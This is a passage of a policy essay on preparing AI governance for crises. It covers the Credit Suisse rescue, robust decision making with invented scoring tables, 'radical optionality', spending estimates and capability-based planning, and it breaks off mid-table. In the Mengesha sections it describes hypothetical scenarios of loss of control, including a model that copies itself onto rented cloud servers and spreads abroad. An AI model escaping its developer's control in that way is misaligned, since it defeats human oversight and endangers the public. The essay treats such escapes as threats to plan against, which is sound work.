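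The plan relied on a procedure called bail-in. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, would have wiped out Credit Suisse's shareholders and turned more than 50 billion francs of the bank's debt into capital, making many of its lenders its owners. FINMA valued the bank in November 2022 and again in March 2023. It drafted the legal decree, reviewed an English translation with foreign regulators, and cut the time it needed to carry out the plan to five days, from between seven and ten. On Saturday 18 March the foreign regulators received near-final documents. The bank could have reopened on the Monday with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators require.

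On Sunday the authorities chose the merger. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on it. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds got nothing. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. According to GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, observed that the original plan would have needed less public support and that the merger overturned the order in which investors expected to take losses.

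The Swiss authorities had several reasons for choosing a takeover over resolution. Three American banks were failing or in trouble that month, and the Swiss feared that imposing huge losses on bondholders would spread the panic. They were unsure that customers would return to Credit Suisse if it had new capital but remained independent. A takeover by a strong bank offered certainty before markets opened on Monday. FINMA also regarded resolution as a last resort, to be used only if no other option would stabilise the bank equally well.

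These reasons stemmed from a mismatch between the plan and the crisis. Bail-in repairs a shortage of capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. It was in trouble because clients no longer trusted it and were withdrawing their money. The plan included a public loan facility of 100 billion francs to deal with withdrawals, but parliament had not yet passed the law creating it, so the plan needed emergency legislation too.

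The Financial Stability Board concludes that the authorities could have carried out the plan, and the foreign regulators involved said they were ready to support it. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission were less comfortable. American investors held much of the debt, and under US law converting it into shares counts as a sale, which the bank must either register or find an exemption for. The Commission does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. The Commission's staff also thought a bank would struggle to assemble the required disclosures over a weekend. Years of legal checking had found the securities-law problem and produced a solution, but doubts about it remained.

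Nobody can now settle whether the plan would have restored confidence. The reviewers interviewed thirteen large investors, who had mostly expected a bail-in and thought the bank's troubles were specific to it. Most of the people whom a Swiss expert group interviewed thought a global crisis less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. But both groups were interviewed months later, and they did not have to make the decision that Sunday. The Board also had an interest in finding its own standards sound. It offers good evidence that the plan could have been carried out, but little evidence that customers would have stayed.

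The preparation was still useful. Officials had spent months drafting the law for the loan facility, for possible use with or without resolution, so the government could introduce it within days to support the merger. The bank's ability to report its cash position and value its assets quickly also helped. If the merger talks had failed, FINMA would have imposed the bail-in that Sunday. Having this fallback probably strengthened the authorities' bargaining position, though the review does not examine this.

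The most damaging omission was a second option. Regulators thought the bank too large and complex to sell whole, so they had not planned for such a sale as part of a resolution. The review recommends being ready to use several tools or a combination of them. The Treasury's short 2008 memo had set out four options for one crisis for much less money, though none in enough detail to carry out. This suggests preparing at least two responses to each of a few crises before perfecting any of them.

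### A deep plan for the wrong crisis

The main objection to working out a few proposals in depth is that the actual crisis will not be the one they were designed for. The work may then be useless. Worse, people may use the proposals anyway because they are ready.

The invasion of Iraq is the usual example of the second danger, and the early-2026 memo itself cites it as a bad use of earlier preparation. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an informal essay, says that a group of Republicans had argued for regime change in Iraq since 1997 and were one faction among several before September 11. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they made officials fear terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, which made it much easier to argue for removing Saddam Hussein. The essay predicts something similar after an AI disaster, when a faction with a prepared proposal may win even if the proposal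 does not address what happened.

However, Iraq is weaker evidence against detailed proposals than it looks. The faction had a settled aim and powerful supporters, but the occupation was badly executed, and dismissing most of the Iraqi army and government did lasting damage. A shallow proposal with determined backers can mislead a government as easily as a detailed one. More detail about the occupation might even have shown how hard it would be. The Swiss case also weakens the argument against detail, since officials had a far more detailed plan and still declined to use it. One difference may be that FINMA regarded its plan as a last resort, while the advocates of invasion had wanted to invade for years.

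Defenders of depth reply that preparing thoroughly for one hard case builds skills and contacts that help in others. The Credit Suisse case partly supports this. The loan facility and the valuations were useful under a different response, but both responses were to the same bank's failure. The early-2026 memo is an example of transfer between crises, from plans for a huge shock to the smaller Hugging Face incident, but it is weak evidence.

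How much carries over depends on what the next crisis requires. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because software companies could use private access to find and repair flaws before attackers did, and a few weeks' head start might have been enough. The same contacts between government and developers would help with a model that could design pathogens, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software patch. A head start helps even less with a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the model and attackers can strip out its safeguards.

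An organisation that prepared only for a cyber crisis would therefore know whom to call in a biological one, but would have few specific requests ready. This is a reason to depart from the advice to plan for the most likely crises. If the three most likely are all cyberattacks, the second and third runbooks will repeat much of the first. Replacing one of them with a runbook for a less likely crisis that needs a different response, such as an engineered pathogen, would teach the organisation more and leave it better prepared if the crisis is not a cyberattack.

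## The case for proposals that hold up in most futures

Someone who writes fifty memos or three runbooks still has to guess which crises to write about. Another approach is to look for robust proposals, which would do acceptably well in most of the futures people can describe, even if each future has another proposal that would suit it better. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for finding such proposals called robust decision making (RDM).

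RDM grew out of an argument about computer models. In April 1982, a British fleet set out on a two-month voyage to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Some RAND researchers distrusted their colleagues' combat simulations and challenged them to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined because they thought the simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. RDM's answer is that a model that cannot predict the future may still help planners find out which assumptions a plan depends on.

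Planners more often begin with a forecast. They decide which future is likeliest and choose the option that does best in it. But if experts disagree about the forecast, the planners may never get as far as comparing options, and if the experts agree on a wrong forecast, the plan may fail. RDM starts from the options instead:

1. The planners list their aims, their options and the uncertainties that matter, and find or build a model that links them. A water agency's model might calculate the cost and reliability of each possible reservoir for any given rainfall and population.
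2. They run each option through many futures, often hundreds or thousands. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. They measure how well each option does. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse an option does in a future than the best option for that future would have done.
4. They look for the conditions under which an option fails.
5. They revise the option to cope with those conditions, or devise a new one, and repeat the analysis.

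Working out what would make a plan fail is often easier than forecasting whether it will. Maven's Notebook's *Navigating the Unknown* (2023) notes that engineers can be confident about how much sea-level rise would make a coastal structure useless, even though nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The philosopher Casey Helgeson describes a simplified analysis of the reservoirs that supply Boston in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018). The analysts wanted a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year, and calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the system below that. Climate scientists then only need to judge whether the region will become too dry, which is easier than predicting its climate in detail.

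A first round of analysis can also suggest options that nobody had listed. In the flood-defence example in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, early results might suggest new arrangements of walls. The analysts might then revise the set of futures to show more clearly the differences that matter to the decision.

### An example with invented numbers

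Suppose a think tank has the resources to develop only one of three proposals for the US government. The first would require companies to have a licence to train their most powerful models. The second is a treaty in which the United States and China would limit such training and inspect each other's data centres. The third would require outside audits of the leading companies' security and safety tests.

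The think tank considers four futures. In one, AI progress slows. In the other three, it is fast, and either one country has a clear lead, the two countries are in a close race, or anyone can download dangerous models. The scores, out of 100, measure how well each proposal would protect the public at a reasonable cost. Licensing does badly in a close race because the government waives the rules to keep up. The treaty is costly if progress slows and the danger recedes. Audits of a few companies achieve little once anybody can run a dangerous model at home.

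| Invented scores | Slow progress (20%) | One leader (50%) | Close race (20%) | Open release (10%) | Expected value | Futures scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 90 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 64 | 2 |
| Treaty | 35 | 45 | 80 | 70 | 52.5 | 2 |
| Audits | 60 | 60 | 55 | 10 | 54 | 3 |

A planner who prepares for the most likely future, in which one country leads, will choose licensing, which scores 80 in that future. Licensing also has the highest expected value, which is the sum of each score multiplied by the probability of its future. But experts could easily disagree about the probabilities by enough to change this result. If the chance of a close race rises from 20% to 31%, and the chance of a single leader falls by the same 11 points, the treaty has a slightly higher expected value.

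The planner calculates regret by subtracting each score from the highest score in its column. For example, if progress slows, the treaty scores 35 and licensing scores 90, so the treaty's regret is 55.

| Regret | Slow progress | One leader | Close race | Open release | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Treaty | 55 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Audits | 30 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

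Under the minimax regret rule, the planner chooses the proposal whose largest regret is smallest, which is the treaty. This rule doesn't require probabilities. Another rule is to choose a proposal that does well enough in most futures. If a score of 50 is good enough, only audits qualify, although they are not the best proposal in any future.

Each rule therefore leads to a different proposal. Similarly, in water planning for the Research Triangle region of North Carolina, different ways of defining and measuring robustness led to substantially different plans.

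In RDM, analysts also revise the original proposals to address their weaknesses. Licensing does worst in a close race, where the government fears falling behind. Drafters could add a section that keeps the licensing rules in force for as long as China applies equivalent ones. Suppose this raises licensing's close-race score from 10 to 50 and lowers its score by five points in every other future. Licensing then has an expected value of 68 and a largest regret of 35, and it does well enough in three futures. It ranks first under two of the decision rules and ties with audits under the third. Real revisions will often be less successful, but finding and repairing a weakness can matter more than the choice of decision rule.

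### The California water study

*A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert 2007) applied RDM to water planning in California's South Coast region, which includes Los Angeles. Helgeson describes the analysis in detail. It compared 24 strategies that combined new supply projects with more efficient use of water. The base plan was the strategy that looked best under the state water department's own demand projections.

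The urban demand model had 16 uncertain inputs, including demographic, economic and behavioural ones. Groves and Lempert ran the strategies through 500 combinations of these inputs for the years 2000 to 2030. They counted the base plan as failing in a future if it cost more than another strategy by over a set amount. They then used an algorithm to search for simple descriptions of the futures in which the plan failed.

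Two sets of conditions accounted for 75% of the failures. In "Soft Landing", the base plan paid for more water than the region needed, and in "Rapid Growth" it paid for too little. Only three of the 16 inputs defined these conditions: population growth, how much water people would save without any new programme, and the cost of efficiency measures. The descriptions were approximate, since the base plan still succeeded in 37% of the futures inside Soft Landing and 39% of those inside Rapid Growth. More complicated descriptions could have fitted the results better but would have been harder for decision-makers to use.

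Groves and Lempert kept the list of 24 strategies fixed, so their study is better evidence for finding a plan's weaknesses than for repairing them. They reduced 16 inputs to two scenarios, so a planner could ask whether Soft Landing or Rapid Growth was likely enough to justify a different strategy. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) later helped a real water supplier, Southern California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency, identify where climate change threatened its long-term plans and evaluate its options for managing the risks.

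### How far the method has reached AI

In 2023 a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, proposed using RDM and related methods for AI governance. The second post outlined a simulation in which governments, companies and users would each follow their own rules. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that did well enough across tens of thousands of scenarios. The post sketched how this might work for fairness in AI systems and for existential risk, but called the sketches very rough and included no working model.

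*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) applies the reasoning behind RDM to the safety policies of the leading AI developers. These policies set out when a company must strengthen its safeguards or withhold a model. Mengesha argues that they are much less useful if prevention fails, especially when a problem involves more than one company or type of hazard. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's control but failed to improve itself, it would be unclear how serious the situation was.

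He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority that would maintain a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario. Each plan would specify the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans, and participants would test the plans in exercises. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

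Mengesha supports this with experiments on cooperation to prevent a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, they stopped investing enough to avoid the catastrophe. He attributes this to doubt about what others would do, which a registry could reduce. But much of the uncertainty about the threshold would remain, so the experiments support a registry only indirectly. The proposal also uses RDM mainly as a way of thinking. Mengesha runs no simulation, and people rather than a computer would find most of the weaknesses in the filed plans.

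RAND has applied similar thinking to AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by how much they depend on when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. Some investments are worthwhile on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if powerful AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense if it is not.

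They also recommend different timing for different policies:

- Security policies should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, before companies release them. Governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines here, because being caught unprepared would cost far more than building the means of evaluation too early.
- Support for research, infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
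- Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the administrative systems in advance, which can take years.

The advice on security applies regret reasoning without numbers, and Sarma and colleagues recognize the danger in this reasoning. A planner can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution, while the losses from premature regulation, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to count. They therefore prefer actions that have some value in every scenario. But they sort the policies by argument and do not score them, so a reader can't tell how much would be lost if each policy were mistimed.

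Their list also looks less robust now than it did in early 2026, because some of the policies could arrive too late. They often contrast AI that arrives around 2030 with AI that arrives around 2050, and the fields of expertise and institutions they recommend take years to build. The 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues leaves little time for that. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their preparations might not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

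Their other recommendations concern forecasting. They want planners to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them revisit their plans. They recommend more varied forecasting methods, independent tests of influential models, outside evaluation of AI systems, faster monitoring, and better tracking inside companies of how much AI research is done by AI. They also want forecasts of how likely events are under different government policies, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

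### The missing model

Nobody appears to have a simulation of AI futures good enough for full RDM. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks models with validated parameters that link what AI can do to how society changes. The influential forecasting models mostly concern AI progress itself, and small teams built them without systematic outside review. RDM would also need a model that takes policies as inputs and produces outcomes people care about. To compare licensing with audits, for example, the model would have to estimate how each affects the chance that a company hides a dangerous result, and there is very little evidence to base that estimate on.

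A model can help compare policies even when it can't predict the future. In an early climate study, RAND analysts compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They generated 1,611 futures, with mid-century greenhouse gas emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten. That range is too wide for a useful forecast, but the analysts still found a clear pattern. Taxes alone did best if new technologies spread easily and climate change did little damage, and a combination of taxes and subsidies did best otherwise.

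However, the climate analysts could use history to keep their model realistic. Every simulated future had to reproduce the economic record from 1950 to 2000, and new technologies could not spread faster than the fastest observed rate. AI modellers have no comparable record of how governments and companies behave during an intelligence explosion. Limiting new technologies to past rates of spread would also exclude the future they want to study.

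There are also practical obstacles. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) notes that analysts must rework existing models to run them many more times than usual, and learn unfamiliar statistical methods. AI can probably make both tasks easier, but faster programming does not provide the missing evidence.

For now, AI policy planners can use a simpler version in which experts score each proposal by judgement, as in the invented example. This version still involves looking for failures and revising the proposals. But it is a poor way to discover surprising combinations of conditions, because the experts consider only a few futures and already have opinions about most of them.

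### Who chooses the futures

A planner who states no probabilities can still give some futures more weight than others by how they divide them up. Suppose the think tank splits open release into three futures, in which a Chinese company, an American company or a thief publishes the dangerous model, and each proposal scores the same in all three as it did in open release. The treaty now does well enough in four of six futures and audits do in only three, so the treaty replaces audits as the choice under the good-enough rule, even though nothing about the world has changed.

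Minimax regret avoids this problem, but its choice depends on which proposals are on the list. Suppose the think tank adds a fourth proposal, a subsidy for using AI, that scores 100 if progress slows and 0 otherwise. None of the rules would select the subsidy, but adding it raises the treaty's largest regret to 65. Minimax regret then switches from the treaty to audits, whose largest regret is 60.

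Computer-generated futures involve similar judgements. As Helgeson explains, experts set the range for each uncertain input, and inputs with wider ranges are more likely to look decisive. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* argues that analyses that claim to treat scenarios neutrally still make assumptions about the range of uncertain factors and whether they vary independently. For example, fast AI progress and intense international rivalry may well go together. If they do, sampling them independently will produce too many futures with only one of them. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* adds that a minority of scenarios in which a system does badly can strongly influence the results.

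This is part of a wider philosophical problem. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether choosing options that are good enough in most futures seems sensible only because people make unstated assumptions about how probable those futures are. If so, robust decision making (RDM) relies on probability judgments that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

One reply is that planners can show how the choice depends on the weights. Researchers in water planning have started to measure this systematically, for example in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020). The RAND climate analysts mapped which policy did better under different probabilities, so that readers could look up the result for their own beliefs. In the invented example, the think tank could report that the treaty does better than licensing once the chance of a close race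 reaches about 31%. Two experts who put that chance at 10% and 25% can then agree on licensing even though they still disagree about the probability. This reply works well if RDM is a way to find out which probabilities matter, but less well if RDM is supposed to avoid using probabilities.

Futures that nobody thought of are a harder problem. The California study held the climate fixed, so a plan that succeeded in all 500 futures might still have failed in a long drought. A computer can find combinations of conditions that people would overlook, but only if somebody has included those conditions in the model. The RAND climate analysts ran an automated search for futures that would contradict their conclusions and found none, but the search covered only the 30 inputs they had chosen.

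Looking directly for ways a proposal could fail helps a little. For example, a licensing law might cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It will fail if developers can train dangerous models with less, whether through better algorithms, better data or a method nobody has imagined. The drafters need to notice that the law assumes dangerous models require that much computing power, but they do not need to foresee why that assumption might fail. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would make a proposal useless or harmful. One load-bearing assumption in the British influenza plan was that infected people would have symptoms.

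### Vague proposals that look robust

A vague proposal can look robust because it commits nobody to anything. "International cooperation", the Canadian workshop's first response to superintelligence, sounds reasonable in almost any future. Each person who scores it can imagine whatever version would suit that future, so the proposal gets credit for several different policies that nobody has written.

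Full RDM gives some protection against vague proposals, because a proposal must be specified precisely before a computer can simulate it. In the RAND climate study, the carbon tax consisted of a starting rate, a yearly increase, and a rate of economic growth below which the government would return the tax to its original level. Planners who score proposals by judgement, as all planners in AI policy currently do, lose this protection. They can replace some of it by scoring only what the text requires a named person or body to do. They can also ask a proposal's supporters to describe a future in which it fails. If the supporters can't think of one, the proposal is probably too vague to assess.

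Mengesha's registry would help, since its entries would include thresholds, actions and resources. But he also explains that companies might resist because vague commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Some might file detailed plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Bonds and exercises would make this harder if the authority could tell when a company had reached its own threshold.

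By this test, some of RAND's recommendations are incomplete. A forum for international coordination could be a permanent body with inspectors or just an annual meeting. The recommendation to build the ability to evaluate AI systems is more specific, because Sarma and colleagues say that evaluators need access to models before release and the technical skill to test them. A planner could add a budget and a responsible agency, then ask when the proposal would fail. Investing in abilities like this is central to capability-based planning, which prepares powers and skills rather than texts.

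A general proposal can still be precise. The clause on what the Treasury could buy in the 2008 rescue was broad enough to remain useful when officials changed their plan. It left the purpose of the spending fairly open, but it gave a named official the legal authority to spend a definite sum. Drafters who want a proposal to survive surprises can leave room for judgement about what to do, as long as they specify who can act and with what resources. The official may use the power badly, so such a clause also needs oversight.

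### Whether robust proposals are mediocre

A proposal that does acceptably in most futures may do very well in none, as audits do in the invented example. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why a planner should settle for a good enough option when they could look for the best one and still take robustness into account. The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. If the think tank raises it from 50 to 60, each of the three proposals passes in two futures, and audits lose their advantage.

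Sometimes robustness requires only a small sacrifice in performance. In the RAND climate study, combining taxes with subsidies was slightly worse than taxes alone in the futures that suited taxes, and much better in most of the others. Planners should check whether this is true of their own proposals, and a regret table makes that fairly easy.

Doing well in most futures is also a poor standard if failure in the others would be catastrophic. Audits score only 10 if anyone can download a dangerous model. A planner might accept that score if it means an inconvenient regulation, but if it means a pandemic, success in the other three futures doesn't make up for it. Planners can add a minimum score that a proposal must reach in every future. A minimum of 30 would exclude both audits and the original licensing proposal but keep the treaty. This protects against disaster, but it also makes the choice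 depend heavily on the worst future on the list, so it matters even more who writes the list.

The objection is even stronger for contingent proposals, because officials may learn which future they are in before they have to choose. If the think tank could prepare both licensing and the treaty, officials could use licensing if progress slowed or one country led, and the treaty in the other two futures. They would have the best available proposal in all four, with no regret. Audits, the robust choice under the good-enough rule, would add nothing. Methods such as adaptive pathways, in which planners decide in advance when to switch from one policy to another, develop this idea.

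Robustness therefore matters most for measures that officials must adopt before they know which future has arrived, or that are hard to change later. A treaty that takes years to negotiate is one example, because a government that waits until it is in a close race will probably start too late. A law that requires companies to report dangerous incidents is another, because officials may need those reports to work out which future they are in.

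## The case for building powers and capabilities instead of proposals

A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents would be useful in many futures, partly because it leaves open how the government should respond. Some people would spend most of the preparation budget on measures like this, which build government capabilities, and leave later decisions to officials who will know more. A capability is something an institution is able to do, such as inspecting a data centre, whichever plan calls for it. Many capabilities depend on a legal power. Inspectors, for example, need a right of entry to inspect a data centre if its owner refuses.

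### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, turned this idea into a strategy for democratic governments. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid strict rules on AI for now and to build up the ability to regulate it well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
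2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such AI will be able to do, what harm or good will come of it, or how society should respond.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Institutions that can provide this oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Uncertainty is a reason to postpone rules, but institutions take so long to build that governments have reason to start on them early. The strategy therefore works best if governments can write rules much faster than they can hire and train the people who enforce them. The 2008 bank rescue fits this pattern, since Congress passed the law in thirteen days but the Treasury was still hiring staff months later. Ordinary legislation is slower, and Winter and Bullock themselves count only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

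They object to early rules because governments have usually predicted technology badly. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also think rules are hard to change once adopted. But they reject leaving AI to the market. They point out that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power do not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

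Many of the measures on Winter and Bullock's list would give governments information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details, such as the results of internal tests, to a federal agency. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. Auditors would later check whether the safety policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees could warn the government of serious dangers without fear of losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Agencies would also set up secure channels for sharing what they learned with one another and with allied governments.

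Other measures would make governments better at acting on the information. Governments would test models themselves and subsidise independent testers. They would write security standards to stop spies from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve corps of industry specialists to call on in an emergency. Some rules might take effect only under stated conditions, and regulators would update the definition of the models the rules cover. Congress would leave state AI laws in force until it decided what federal rule should replace them.

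Winter and Bullock do not think these measures would be useful in every future. If AI progress levels off, most would be redundant. If transformative AI is imminent and already dangerous, governments might need substantive rules as well.

### How much the stakes justify spending

The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock want governments to put "almost unlimited" money, effort and political capital into keeping their options open. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would repay it a thousand times over. They seem to have softened the wording since, as Clark quotes the essay in *Import AI 456* with "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited".

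The argument leaves out the size of the effect, which can determine whether a programme is worth funding even when the stakes are the same. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of lowering the risk that AI kills everyone in the United States. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the country's 340 million lives are worth $3,400 trillion. If success would lower the risk by one in 10,000, the programme's expected benefit is about $17 billion, far more than its cost. If success would lower the risk by one in a million, the expected benefit is $170 million, less than a fifth of the cost.

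The Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated what the stakes would justify. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the best division, the ratio of risk spending to consumption equals three numbers multiplied together:

- The effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure.
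- The risk itself, for which he uses 1%.
- The value of a person's remaining life, divided by a year's consumption. For an average American this is about 180.

Their product is 0.018, so society should spend the equivalent of about 1.8% of consumption on reducing the risk. In a fuller model, where spending becomes less effective as it grows, his central assumptions imply spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The average over many combinations of assumptions is above 8%. None of these figures includes any value for future generations.

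However, the best amount to spend is zero in some of Jones's cases, typically when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. His central case assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that spending can remove, but nobody has measured this share. On a simplified version of his formula, the best amount falls to zero if the true share is below about a sixth. Jones's work therefore supports very large spending on measures that probably work, but it does not show that high stakes justify spending on almost anything.

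A result from computer security supports the same conclusion. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions about how spending prevents breaches, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects to suffer without protection. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the best amount is often far less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. For a loss as large as extinction, 37% is hardly a limit, but diminishing returns still matter for AI. A government learns a lot from hiring its first fifty good evaluators, but there may not be five thousand to hire.

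None of this justifies keeping spending at its current level. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, up to $10 million. That is about three cents per American, while one per cent of GDP would be about $850. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to authorise $20 million a year from 2027. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had said the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Jones's totals cover every way of reducing the risk, including technical research, so they do not show how much a testing centre should get. Still, a much weaker claim than Winter and Bullock's would justify Obernolte's figure.

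Political capital is harder to increase than a budget this small. A Congress that passes 27 laws in a year cannot put unlimited effort into any of them, and a senator who spends months on whistleblower protections has less time for security standards. Telling legislators that every measure is worth almost any effort does not help them decide which to pass first.

### The defence planners' version

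Military planners have struggled with this choice for decades. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, written for the Pentagon in 2002, defines capability-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges "while working within an economic framework". It rejects a "blank-check policy" of preparing for anything that might conceivably happen.

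From the 1960s, the Pentagon mostly planned for one or two very demanding wars, assuming that forces able to win those could handle anything else. This worked reasonably well while the enemy was the Soviet Union, which threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In the 1990s, planners switched to planning for a pair of wars against Iraq and North Korea, with set warning times. Davis thought planners had begun to treat these example wars as the ones that would happen.

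His alternative resembles designing a helicopter. The designer does not know where pilots will fly it, but can consider many possible uses and learn that it must cope with mountains and with desert dust that wears down the blades. Defence planners would likewise imagine many wars, then pick out a few hard tasks that come up in several of them. One such task was to halt an invading army within about 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so planners can tell, without knowing which country will invade, that commanders would need working communications and intelligence on the first day of the war.

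The Pentagon adopted capability-based planning in its 2001 defence review because it could not know who would threaten the United States decades later but could anticipate how an adversary might fight. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) quotes this reasoning. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, went back to planning mostly for specific, current dangers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*. An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls the contrast between planning for threats and planning for capabilities a false one, since both kinds of planner study threats and differ in how many they consider. On this view, planners must choose how to divide money between gaps they can already see and needs that may never arise. Capability-based planning still requires scenarios, and planners who choose them badly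 will build the wrong capabilities.

### Applying the method to AI

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues applied the approach to crises caused by AI. They chose four kinds of threat: people losing control of AI, a small group using AI to seize power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. To avoid collecting only the scenarios they already had in mind, they varied each threat along three yes-or-no dimensions.

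| Threat | Dimensions along which scenarios vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether few or many people have access to the AI; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the user has authority to use the AI in this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
| AI and biology | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the user has authority; whether few or many people have access |
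| AI and cyberattacks | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether few or many people have access; whether the AI acts without human approval |

Three such dimensions give eight combinations per threat, or 32 in all. The library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe ones.

They then listed 65 government capabilities. Each one pairs a function, such as containing or verifying, with a target, such as AI models or the computing power that runs them. This definition is more precise than ordinary usage. Pentagon staff had used "capability" to mean an objective, the tasks that serve it, and the unit that carries them out.

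Raters judge each capability in each scenario by three yes-or-no tests. A capability is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it, deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time, and necessary if the response would fail without it. Raters also score effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means the outcome is the same as if the government did nothing, and 3 means the capability changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means the government spends only money and effort, and 3 means lasting harm or harm to people who were in little danger from the crisis. Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to human existence).

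Two invented scenarios illustrate the capability to cut off computing power. In the first, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Its developer notices on the second day and tells the government, and on the fifth day the copy starts to rent servers abroad. In the second, a small group uses a downloaded model on its own computers to design a pathogen, and doctors find the first patients.

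| Invented ratings | Escaped model | Homemade pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 1 |
| Necessary | Yes | No |
| Side effects | 2 | 3 |
| Deployable without preparation | No | No |
| Severity of scenario | 3 | 2 |

Raters assess the capability at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. For the escaped model, this is the second day. A shutdown then would stop the model but would also interrupt service to other customers, including some hospitals. Raters assess improvisation at the last moment before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful. The government would have until the fifth day to find the legal authority and the right people at the cloud company, which is probably too little time. In the pathogen scenario, the capability applies because the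 group might be designing a second strain. But officials do not know where the group's few computers are, and a shutdown broad enough to reach them would harm millions of people while the outbreak continued.

A decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking, by counting the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. Mengesha and colleagues compare five:

| Rule | Conditions for a scenario to count | Escaped model | Homemade pathogen |
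|---|---|---|---|
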